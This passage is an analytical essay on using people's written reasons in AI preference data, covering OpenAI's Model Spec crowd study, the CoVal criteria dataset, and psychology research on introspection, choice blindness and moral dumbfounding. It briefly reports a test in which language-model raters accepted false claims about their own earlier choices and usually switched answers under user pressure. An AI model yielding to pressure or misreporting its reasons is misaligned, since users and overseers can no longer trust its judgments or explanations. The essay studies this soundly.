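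The ranker had also learned from data about human preferences before this study. Some of the 80% may therefore come from that earlier training rather than the Spec. OpenAI could measure this by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec.

### Two ways of turning reasons into rules

OpenAI tried two methods of drafting changes to address the biggest gaps. In the automated method, a reasoning model read the rankings and justifications, looked for patterns of disagreement and proposed new wording. The ranker then ranked the responses again using that wording, and OpenAI selected the proposals that brought the ranker's results closer to the participants' rankings. In one version, the reasoning model read large batches of conversations, which could reveal broad patterns. In another, it read one conversation at a time, which let it consider subtler issues. The two versions produced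 many of the same proposals.

This resembles the rewording test for the dementia message, except that no person judges the new wording. If OpenAI added the sentence "A comforting untruth does not count as damage," the ranker would presumably place the message higher and match the judgments of more of the 12 people who accepted it. That would show that the sentence changes how a model applies the rule, but not whether the 8 objectors had misunderstood the old rule or would reject the new one.

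In the other method, a researcher read the participants' preferences and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then gave each justification a stance code, according to whether it supported the intent behind a change, refuted it or didn't comment on it. The third code meant that silence wasn't counted as rejection. This was the study's most careful use of the written reasons, because a proposed change could fail if participants had argued against it.

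The researcher also noticed things that the automated method missed. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a person can't read everything once a study grows much beyond 1,000 participants, and the automated method works far better for larger studies.

Both methods have to generalize from a reason about one conversation to a rule for all conversations. A participant who praises the dementia message for its kindness hasn't considered a nephew who wants to tell his uncle a comforting lie about a will. OpenAI acknowledges that it could only be sure by asking people about the proposed rule itself and its effects on the model, but it did not ask the participants about its final proposals.

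### Clarifications and changes of principle

OpenAI sorted its proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. A proposal was a clarification if the Spec's principles already supported the behavior participants wanted but its wording left that behavior open to interpretation. It was a change of principle if the behavior conflicted with those principles. OpenAI was less likely to adopt changes to rules high in the Spec's hierarchy, including those that users and developers can't override.

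Whether a revision clarifies a rule or changes its principle depends on what OpenAI meant by the rule, not on whether raters disagreed because of ambiguity or values. Suppose OpenAI wanted to side with the 12 raters who accepted the message in the dementia case. Given the same reasons from raters, the new sentence would be a clarification if OpenAI had never intended "damages" to cover comforting lies, and a change of principle if it had intended to forbid them.

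OpenAI adopted new wording on political content, among other changes, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study. It did not adopt a proposal on tailored political content. LLMBase reports that OpenAI also deferred erotica for adults until it had done more research and product work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an erotica feature in October 2025, but testers had trouble removing references to bestiality and incest. By March 2026 the company was retreating from adult content, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026).

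OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed the participants' preferences against risks that the participants had no reason to think about, such as that looser rules could enable mass manipulation or that a model could misread a user's intent. Participants also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI and the participants may therefore have disagreed more about facts than about values. OpenAI could have tested this by describing the risk of mass political persuasion to a new group and asking whether they still wanted tailored political content.

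The reviewers made the final decision, and participants could not answer the arguments against them. The reviewers may still have been right to say no. OpenAI describes public input in similar terms in its 2026 account of how it revises the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final version.

### Turning reasons into rated criteria

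Five months after the first study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria that participants had rated and written. For each request, a participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10 and could add others. A positive rating meant that a response should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and a number further from zero meant that the participant cared more.

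The researchers used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "+1" and "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 requests with around 15,000 criteria, or about 15 per request. They published a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version, which removes them. For the core version, they used language models and human review to reword every criterion as something to do or avoid, merge duplicates and keep up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict.

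One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants favored both a criterion that the model should state a clear moral objection and one that it should stay neutral and non-judgmental "instead of scolding or applauding the user". The core version includes neither criterion. Under it, the model should warn about legal risks, challenge stereotypes, mention the business advantages of including women in leadership and avoid encouraging men-only advertising. A developer could train a model on that list, but finding out what participants disagreed about would require the full version.

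Signed ratings are a good way to collect stances because everyone who rates a criterion has to take a position on it. However, when a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. If everyone who judged a request saw the same six ready-made criteria, about nine of the typical 15 criteria have only one person's rating. These can reveal a consideration that OpenAI hadn't thought of, but they can't show whether anyone disagrees with it.

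Hitzig and colleagues also combined the criteria into a score for each response. In the full version, each criterion that a response satisfies contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)<sup>1/4</sup>

and they divide the total by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives extra weight to criteria that more people rated, but not much. If 16 people give a criterion an average of +4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8. A criterion that one person wrote and rated +10 contributes 10.

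Averaging can also hide a split completely. Suppose the dementia case had the criterion "Refuse to write anything untrue", and the 8 objectors rated it +9 while the 12 accepters rated it −6. The mean would be (8 × 9 − 12 × 6) / 20 = 0, so the criterion that best explained the disagreement would contribute nothing to the score. The full dataset includes each person's rating, so researchers can still look for criteria with both strongly positive and strongly negative ratings.

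### Testing the criteria on new responses

Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study to test whether the scores predict what people prefer. It used 140 of the requests and had 982 participants, 685 from the first study and 297 new ones. For each request, participants ranked three responses: the crowd's original favorite, a version that a language model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version that it had rewritten only to be more helpful and clear.

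When two responses had different scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, for 75% of pairs with the full version and 76% with the core version.

Individual results are lower partly because raters disagree with one another. If 70% of raters preferred the same response in every pair, even a perfect prediction of the majority's choice would match only 70% of individual choices. A score that identified the majority's choice on 75% of pairs would match 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of individual choices, close to the reported result.

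The natural benchmark is how often two raters who judged the same pair chose the same response. Hitzig and colleagues calculated this rate and drew it as a line on their chart, but they don't state the number in the text. In the imaginary example, it would be 0.70² + 0.30² = 58%. A score that matched 60% of choices would then predict a rater's choice slightly better than another rater's choice would.

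The participants' criteria may not fully account for the 75%. The language model had improved both rewrites over up to three rounds. If that made them fuller than the original, they would tend to meet more criteria, and people might prefer them for other reasons. The most useful comparison is between the two rewrites, since only one used the criteria, but the published averages combine that comparison with the others.

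The criteria matched the crowd's order less often on the original responses, with the full version matching on 61% of pairs and the core version on 58%. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the later ones because the original responses had a wider range of scores. But they also found that larger differences in score predict preferences more reliably, so a wider range should have made the crowd's order easier to predict.

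On those same original responses, participants had agreed with the Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time. People's own criteria therefore seem to have predicted their rankings less well than a model with the company's rulebook did, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and the ranker could take account of everything in a response. People may have written down only some of what mattered to them, or the scoring method may have lost much of what they wrote.

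### Looking for splits within the crowd

The August study concentrated on preferences that most participants shared and left disagreements among them for future research. OpenAI was therefore looking for places where these shared preferences differed from the Spec. The difference could be large even when participants agreed with each other, for example if all 20 raters accepted the dementia message and the Spec forbade it.

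Rankings can also make people look more united than they are. One request in the sample on Hugging Face was for a scene in which the villain of a dating game uses an ethnic slur. All four responses included one. Ten of the 14 participants ranked the same response first, and two others tied it for first. But six participants flagged none of the responses as unacceptable, four flagged some and four flagged all of them. One participant wrote that the slur "shouldn't be used in any context by a chatbot". Another saw nothing too inappropriate in the responses "considering what was asked".

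This looks like a difference in values about whether the model should help at all. The rankings couldn't show it because participants had no refusal to rank. The 80% agreement with the ranker has the same problem, because two people can agree on which response is least bad and still disagree about whether the model should have written any of them.

Another request in the sample asked whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens. Again there were 14 participants, and each of the four responses was somebody's favorite:

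| Response | First by personal preference | First for the world |
|---|---|---|
| A: No, and people should be free to work anywhere | 2 | 2 |
| B: No, this is the free market at work | 2 | 1 |
| C: There are arguments on both sides | 7 | 9 |
| D: No, capitalism is to blame | 3 | 1 |

One more participant ranked C and D equally when thinking about the world. Three people who personally preferred another response chose C for the world, and one switched away from C. So some of the split in personal preferences came from people answering for themselves rather than for the world.

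Most participants who preferred C praised it for covering both sides, but one who preferred D called it "a great, balanced response", and one who preferred A praised its neutrality. A topic code for balance would therefore appear among the reasons for choosing different responses and seem to explain none of the disagreement. These participants apparently all wanted a balanced response but disagreed about which one was balanced. A clearer definition of balance might help, or it might lead to an argument about values.

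Other participants gave different reasons for their preferences. A second participant who preferred A liked getting a direct answer and added, "Sometimes I don't want a whole text." One who preferred B wrote that it describes immigrants applying for jobs and providing documents, but B doesn't describe this. This participant had also flagged B as unacceptable before ranking it first. The ranking was probably a task error, but without the written reason and the flag, it would look like a sincere vote for the free market.

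Four of the 14 thought the question had a single correct answer. Each of them put a different response first.

These examples involve very few people, and it is easy to find a plausible explanation in 14 rationales. But the full dataset has two ranking rationales for each of 18,384 judgments, along with ratings of individual criteria. Researchers could use these to look for explanations of the deepest disagreements, but they would need new participants to test each explanation, since OpenAI didn't vary the wording or the facts. More familiar cases would also help, since in 41% of judgments participants said they were not at all likely to ask a chatbot anything like the request they had read.

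Others seem to have made little use of the written reasons so far. One derived dataset, in AlphaNeural's *coval-ha*, converts the rankings into pairs of better and worse responses. It leaves out ties and pairs ranked next to each other. If a participant ranked A first, B second, and C and D joint last, it keeps only A over C and A over D.

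## Can people report why they chose as they did?

OpenAI's participants explained their rankings after making them, as raters usually do. Codes based on such explanations can show why raters disagreed only if the explanations give the reasons that actually led to their choices. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how well people can report such reasons.

Much of the argument goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their view, people who are asked for a reason infer a plausible cause for their judgment and mistake that inference for a memory.

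### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

In one of their studies, 52 passersby looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and when the interviewer suggested that it had influenced them, virtually everyone denied it. A shopper who praised the weave can't have been right about why they chose that pair, because the others had the same weave.

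In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, including "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair doubled the share of students who gave the related answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason. They gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide" or "I like the Tide box".

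People can even get cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms, although these were essentially the same in both versions. Their dislike of him had made these features seem unpleasant, but they said the features had caused the dislike.

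Nisbett and Wilson compare people's explanations of their choices to what people say when asked why they enjoyed a party. Someone who replies "I liked the people" may just have considered why people generally enjoy parties and then checked that no enemies were there.

Nisbett and N. Bellows tested this idea. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had superb grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how intelligent, likable, sympathetic and flexible she was, and then said how each detail had affected each judgment. A separate group never saw the file and only guessed how such details would affect someone's judgments.

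For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated closely with the real effects (0.94). For the other three judgments, the correlations were 0.14, 0.11 and −0.31. The women who had only guessed did just as well on intelligence (0.98) and about as badly on the rest. Everybody knows that good grades suggest intelligence, so the readers could have reported that effect correctly without observing anything in their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

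The three low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each compares averages for five details, so it apparently rests on five points. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with almost any true value.

A developer can use a correct reason whether the rater observed it or guessed it. But people who guess will give a plausible reason even when something else caused their choice. "It's a lie" is an obvious reason to object to the dementia message, so a rater might write it even if they objected because the message sounded cold or because they were tired by their fortieth case of the afternoon.

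Nisbett and Wilson expect reports to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. They cite clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who are taught what to consider and who reported what they did consider with at least some accuracy. A rater applying a clear principle is in a similar position. But in the dementia case, honesty, kindness, grief and the daughter's judgment are all plausible reasons for a verdict, so a rater can easily name the wrong one.

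### The replies

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledged that people may often have been right that something else mattered more. In the detergent study, for example, 20% of students who had learned a pair gave the related answer, but about 10% would have given it anyway. So for about half of those who said "Tide", the explanation "My mother uses Tide" could be correct.

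Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published a reply in 1978, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute. The last objection would be fair if wrong reports were taken as proof that people can't introspect and correct ones were dismissed as good guesses. But the comparison with outsiders could refute Nisbett and Wilson's position by showing that people know more about their own choices than outsiders can guess.

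Smith and Miller also suspected that the argument protected other theories from awkward results. In one experiment, insomniacs took a dummy pill that they believed would make them more alert, and they reported falling asleep 28% faster. The researchers thought the insomniacs had blamed the pill, rather than their worries, for their restlessness. None of the insomniacs recognized this account. They said they slept better because an exam was over, or because things were improving with a girlfriend. Either people can't report such thoughts or they never had them, and the second possibility would count against the researchers' theory. Nisbett and Wilson answered that the pills must have changed something, whatever people had been thinking, and that people did not credit the pills.

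In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) tried to work out when verbal reports can be trusted. In their model, people can report whatever they are currently paying attention to, but they can lose this information within seconds once their attention moves on. If they are then asked about it, or about something they never paid attention to, they infer an answer.

Ericsson and Simon found three faults in the questions behind Nisbett and Wilson's evidence. Some questions invited speculation, such as why people supposed they had put up with more electric shock than average. Others required information participants had never had, such as how they would have reacted in a different version of the experiment. Many also came too late. Nisbett and Wilson say most participants were questioned immediately, often within seconds, but even a few seconds can be too long if people have started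 thinking about something else.

The two sides also interpret an experiment by Norman Maier differently. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and most soon found the answer, but fewer than a third of them reported the hint. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention the hint. Those who didn't mention it said that the answer had come all at once, so they may have had no intermediate thoughts to report. Nisbett and Wilson point out that some people had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that one instead. Asking sooner might help people who left out the hint, but it is hard to see how it would help those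 who credited the wrong one.

People seem to report their reasons very well when they are consciously following a rule. In a card-sorting study that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants gave reasons consistent with where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. This gives more reason to trust rationales from raters who work through the wording of a principle than from raters who read the dementia message, feel uneasy and object.

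The two papers disagree, but both accept that people can report what they were paying attention to, and neither expects people to observe directly what caused a judgment. Ericsson and Simon warn that people often can't access their motives and reasons directly, or at all. It may therefore help to ask raters "What went through your mind as you read the message?" immediately after they give their verdict. A rater can truthfully report picturing the father at the window even if she can't tell whether that picture changed her verdict.

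#### Newer evidence that people know how they choose

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between rental homes that varied on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate from the choices how much weight each person had given each attribute, then compared these estimates with the weights people reported. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a repeat. In a third study, with choices between real movies, it was 0.57.

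These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

People also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test by judging their own weights more accurately than observers did. The observers saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, but their average correlation was still lower, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. The observers could also have guessed from general knowledge, so people probably did have some inside knowledge.

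Morris and colleagues attribute some of the earlier pessimism about people's self-reports to studies in the 1970s and 1980s that assumed everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results. Only 40% of the participants in their own study chose that way. The others used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. A researcher who fitted the weigh-and-add model to these people's choices would wrongly conclude that they had misreported their weights.

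However, the conditions favored accurate reports. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and every choice involved the same nine attributes. About half of those in the home studies relied on only one attribute, which is easy to report, though the averages stayed high without them (0.75 and 0.82). Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured, including how insightful people thought they were, reliably predicted it. A developer therefore couldn't use a questionnaire about these traits to find the raters who know their own reasons.

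The stocking study and the home study may both be right, because they tested different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people were deliberately comparing, while the stocking study tested the effect of an item's position, which hardly anyone would think of as a reason for choosing it. A rater comparing two responses may know that she put honesty above kindness but not realize that the order of the responses also swayed her.

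### Choice blindness

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group's choices, but it doesn't show which individuals were influenced. To show that one person's account of one choice is false, researchers need a choice that the person definitely didn't make. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that nobody had built a research program on Nisbett and Wilson's work, and they offered their own method as a remedy. They secretly swap a person's choice for the rejected option, then ask why the person chose it. Failing to notice the swap is called *choice blindness*, and people who don't notice often defend the option they had rejected.

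Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, first tried this on 120 people, using photographs of women's faces. The experimenter held up two photographs, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then turned the photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. Each participant saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used hidden duplicate cards to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected.

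Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Adding those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but how alike the two faces were made no difference.

Three coders rated how detailed, emotional and confident each explanation was, without knowing which ones followed a swap. Explanations of swapped choices scored the same as those of genuine ones. Some explanations of swapped choices could only be about the wrong face. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde might say they chose the woman for her dark hair. This is *confabulation*, sincerely giving a false account of one's own reasons. Other explanations could only be about the original choice, such as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman praised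 her smile. Others were too general to assign to either face.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also confabulate about the choices they really made, since the two sets of explanations look so similar. The experiment doesn't establish this, because people may report real reasons when they remember them and invent reasons in much the same words when they don't. But the similarity means that a reader can't tell true reasons from false ones by how detailed or confident they are.

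#### Moral and political views

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested whether people know their moral views better than their taste in faces. As Corbyn describes in *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*, 160 volunteers rated how far they agreed with 12 statements about general moral principles or issues in the news. The researchers had rigged the paper survey to reverse some of these answers, so that a person who had agreed with a statement now seemed to have endorsed the opposite. They then asked participants to explain their views.

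Participants noticed between 33% and 50% of the reversals at the time, according to the summary in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). That is much better than the 13% for faces, but at least half still went unnoticed. Some participants gave good arguments for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. This is more worrying for a developer, because a coder would take a good argument for a considered moral position.

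Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) note in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* that the effect appears in many other kinds of choice, including choosing jams by taste, teas by smell and objects by feel. They also cite a study in which the method strongly influenced people's voting intentions a week before a national election.

#### Swaps that change later choices

Their own experiment tested whether the effect lasts. Forty people, mostly students, chose between pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped some of the choices. They later chose from the same pairs again, without any swaps. If the experimenter had not swapped the first choice, they picked the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, this fell to 56.6%. When they had not noticed the swap, it was 43.8%, so they picked the face they had originally rejected more than half the time.

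People with weak preferences may be more likely to miss a swap, which would exaggerate the last figure. The comparison between 93.3% and 56.6% avoids this problem because it includes the swaps that people noticed. The change also appeared when participants rated the faces one at a time at the end. They rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points above the rejected one on a ten-point scale if there had been no swap, and 0.2 points above it if there had been one.

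A developer who contacts raters with follow-up questions should therefore make sure the records are right. If the developer mistakenly tells one of the eight objectors in the dementia case that she accepted the message, she may sincerely explain why it was acceptable and continue to believe that it was.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action, and this also changed their later preferences. People may sometimes keep track of what they did, such as pointing to the left, better than they keep track of what they wanted.

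#### Did people really miss the swaps?

Participants may notice a swap and say nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out that people were just afraid to mention something odd. But people can register something without being able to report it. Wu cites a 2025 study by Grassi and colleagues, in which pupil measurements suggest that some people who reported nothing had still registered the swap.

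How people are questioned also matters. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment but guided participants through describing how they had made some of their choices, and participants then detected more of the swaps. They had apparently kept some memory of the choice that a plain "why?" did not bring back, as Ericsson and Simon might have predicted. But the guidance required a skilled interviewer, and developers collecting thousands of rationales can usually offer raters only a text box.

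### Swapped AI responses

Wu tried the method on people rating AI responses. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. After 10 of the comparisons, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the rater to justify the choice. Four of each rater's 10 pages showed the response they had rejected.

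Raters openly identified 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected by Wu's measure. Wu also had language models judge which response each justification described:

| Justification | Example | Number | Share of the 182 unnoticed swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the swap | "This is not the answer I selected" | 18 | |
| Describes the response actually chosen | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" | 69 | 38% |
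| Describes the swapped response | "It provides a clear list of steps" | 42 | 23% |
| Generic | "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 39% |

Only 42 of the 182 unnoticed swaps (23%) led to a justification that was clearly about the response the rater hadn't chosen. Of the 111 justifications specific enough to match to a response, 62% matched the one the rater had chosen. The 91% non-detection rate therefore doesn't mean that 91% of raters' reasons were confabulated.

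Wu interprets these 69 justifications as a sign of implicit memory, in which raters detect the swap without being able to identify it. A simpler explanation is that some raters may have remembered what they liked and typed it without rereading the page. They would have missed the swap, but their reasons could still be accurate.

The 42 are harder to excuse. One rater compared two answers to a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The rater called this "specific and accurate information" and quoted the part about brightness. That justification cannot explain why the rater chose the answer about Venus.

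#### How far the result can be trusted

All 18 detections came from 11 of the 50 raters, and the other 39 identified none of their four swaps. Wu's margin of error (86% to 94% undetected) is calculated as if the 200 trials were independent, so it understates the uncertainty. Nine raters who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. Some may have noticed at the time and decided not to say so, though being asked could also have prompted the thought.

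The count of 42 also depends on the coders. Four language models made the first classification, which Wu says was checked manually. Three more language models then reviewed only the justifications that seemed to describe the swapped response, and reclassified 13 of them. The earlier count was presumably 55, or 30% of the unnoticed swaps instead of 23%. The other categories had no second review, which might have reclassified some of the 69 too. Wu agrees that having people check a subset would increase confidence in the result.

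The page made swaps hard to catch because it showed only one response, with no letter to identify it. Professional platforms often keep both responses in view, as the ELOQUENT interface did. A rater who can see both, with the wrong one marked as the winner, is much more likely to notice the swap.

Many of the choices may also have been close. The two responses in a pair could be similar, since Wu only required them to differ by a little over a tenth of their text. The raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Someone who barely preferred one answer can easily find something to praise in the other. Raters who object to the dementia message probably care more about their verdict, so the rates from the moral survey may be a better guide to how many of them would notice a reversal.

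Language models that act as raters have similar problems. Wu told 15 of them, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, but the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could still see their first answer and the reasons they had given for it. When Wu repeated the test showing only their choice, without the reasons, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to accepting 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly all of them. Models gave in far more often to open pressure. When the user said that the other response was much better, the typical model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. All these models are now old, so newer ones may behave differently. But developers can't assume that a model's explanation gives the real reason for its choice, any more than a person's does.

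### Generic and specific rationales

More than a third of the justifications from Wu's raters were generic, even though the raters had to write a minimum amount and couldn't paste text. "Good response. I like it" could accompany any choice, so it can't help explain why raters split. Coders should give such rationales their own code instead of guessing what the rater had in mind, so that the developer can report how many there are on each side. In the dementia case, only eight of the 12 acceptances came with a usable reason.

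A specific rationale is more useful to the developer, but its detail isn't evidence that it is true. The rater who praised the Lucifer answer was specific, fluent and apparently sincere. Auditors who grade explanations for detail, as Meta's did, can tell whether a rater made an effort, but not whether the rater had that reason before choosing. Coders likewise shouldn't assume that a well-argued objection is more likely than "it's just wrong" to be the actual reason for a choice.

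Checking a rationale against the response sometimes shows that the rationale is unreliable. One of OpenAI's participants, for example, praised a response for something it didn't say. Coders can easily flag mismatches like this if they have the response in front of them. A rationale that matches the response may still be confabulated, since a rater can describe a response accurately and be wrong about why they chose it.

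Specific rationales are most useful for suggesting which word to redefine or which fact to stipulate for the next group of raters. That group's verdicts can then show whether the reason mattered.

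## What does moral dumbfounding show about stated moral reasons?

People in the stocking and photograph studies nearly always gave a reason, even when it was wrong. In other experiments, people showed *moral dumbfounding*, which means they kept their moral verdict even though they couldn't give a reason they could defend. If this is common, many raters who object to the dementia message would still object even if they could no longer defend any of the reasons they had written down.

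### The original interviews

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed 31 University of Virginia students about stories in which somebody breaks a taboo without hurting anyone. In the best-known story, Julie and Mark, a sister and brother on vacation from college, sleep together once. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. In another story, a research assistant in a pathology lab takes home flesh from a body the lab was about to discard and eats it.

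The students said whether the behavior was OK and why, and the interviewer played devil's advocate. If a student mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer pointed to the two forms of birth control. If a student mentioned emotional damage, the interviewer replied that the siblings felt closer. The interviewer's main rebuttals were that nobody had been harmed and that an act can be disgusting without being wrong.

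At first, 20% of the 31 students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK. By the end, 32% did, so only about four students had changed their minds. Many of the others dropped their arguments, looked doubtful or resorted to declarations such as "It's just wrong to do that!" Some said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

The remaining 68% includes everyone who kept a negative verdict, including any who still had a reason, so it is not the rate of dumbfounding, though it is sometimes taken as that. The study appeared only as a departmental report from Lund University, without peer review, and nobody directly replicated it for 17 years.

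### Haidt's social intuitionist model

In 2001, Jonathan Haidt used these interviews to support a broader theory, the *social intuitionist model*. In this model, a moral verdict usually begins as an intuition, a sense that something is good or bad that people have without being aware of having weighed anything. They reason afterward, mostly to defend the verdict and persuade others. An argument can still change someone's verdict by setting off a new intuition, but Haidt thinks people seldom change their own minds by reflecting in private.

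On this account, someone who hears about Julie and Mark feels a flash of disgust, condemns them and then looks for a reason. The interviewer can refute the reasons, but the person still feels disgusted and still condemns the pair.

Kohlberg and his followers assumed that the reasons people gave had produced their verdicts. If Haidt is right, their decades of interviews mostly record which arguments people in a community find respectable. Anyone who codes rationales would have the same problem. A codebook for the dementia case would describe how people defend honesty and kindness, but it might explain little about why 12 raters accepted the message and 8 objected.

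The interviews support Haidt's conclusion only if the students had no reasons. A person can have a reason but be unable to put it into words, or can give up defending it to an interviewer who keeps rejecting it.

### Did the students believe the story?

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that most people never accept that the siblings' night was harmless. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but doubted that the relationship would be unaffected (25) and that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

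The researchers then ran a version of the original interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. The interviewer ended the rebuttal by saying that "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 students who heard this changed their verdict, although the average number of reasons they gave fell from about two to fewer than one. Fifteen of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. By the usual signs, most of the 21 were dumbfounded. Yet when the researchers asked directly, all 21 said they couldn't believe that the siblings' behavior would have no bad consequences.

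The students also dropped reasons that the rebuttal hadn't addressed. "It could have harmed them" is still true of a risky act that turned out well, and "incest is immoral" doesn't depend on harm. Ten students had given reasons that didn't depend on harm, and seven of them later said they had no strong reason. When the interviewer pointed out such contradictions, the students agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm was possible.

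In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no basis for condemning the siblings. They surveyed 53 students over a semester and found 14 who accepted that the siblings came to no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if nobody is harmed. Only four of the 14 had condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another changed her mind about harmless norm-breaking, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of the original 53.

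This estimate is probably too low. The researchers ruled out anyone who held a belief that could justify the verdict, whether or not the belief had contributed to it. Some students may have decided that the siblings did wrong and then inferred that harm must follow, a possibility that Royzman and colleagues acknowledge. Their third study can't exclude it, because they asked about harm four weeks after asking for the verdict.

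### Risk as an unspoken reason

*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) offers an explanation that works even if people believe the story. People condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely because the driver could have killed somebody. Julie and Mark also took a risk, and a critic can still object to that risk after being told that no harm came of it.

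In surveys about several taboo acts, people who thought harm was more likely also judged the behavior more wrong, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.64. But disgust predicted the verdicts better in five of the six stories for which the researchers measured both. For Julie and Mark, who were first cousins in this version, the correlation with the verdict was 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for perceived likelihood of harm. Royzman and colleagues had found that disgust was much the weaker predictor, though they measured disgust differently. So the correlations don't favor either side.

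Stanley and colleagues also ran an experiment with 636 people. Half read about three ways things could have gone wrong, such as the family finding out. The others read about three neutral variations, such as the cabin being in the mountains. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, reading about the risks raised the average from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for eating human flesh.

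A reason can therefore make this kind of verdict harsher, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasons only justify it after the fact. But the effect was small, and people in the neutral group condemned the behavior too. To show that risk had produced their verdicts, the researchers would have needed to remove the risk and see whether people stopped condemning the behavior.

### Making dumbfounding measurable

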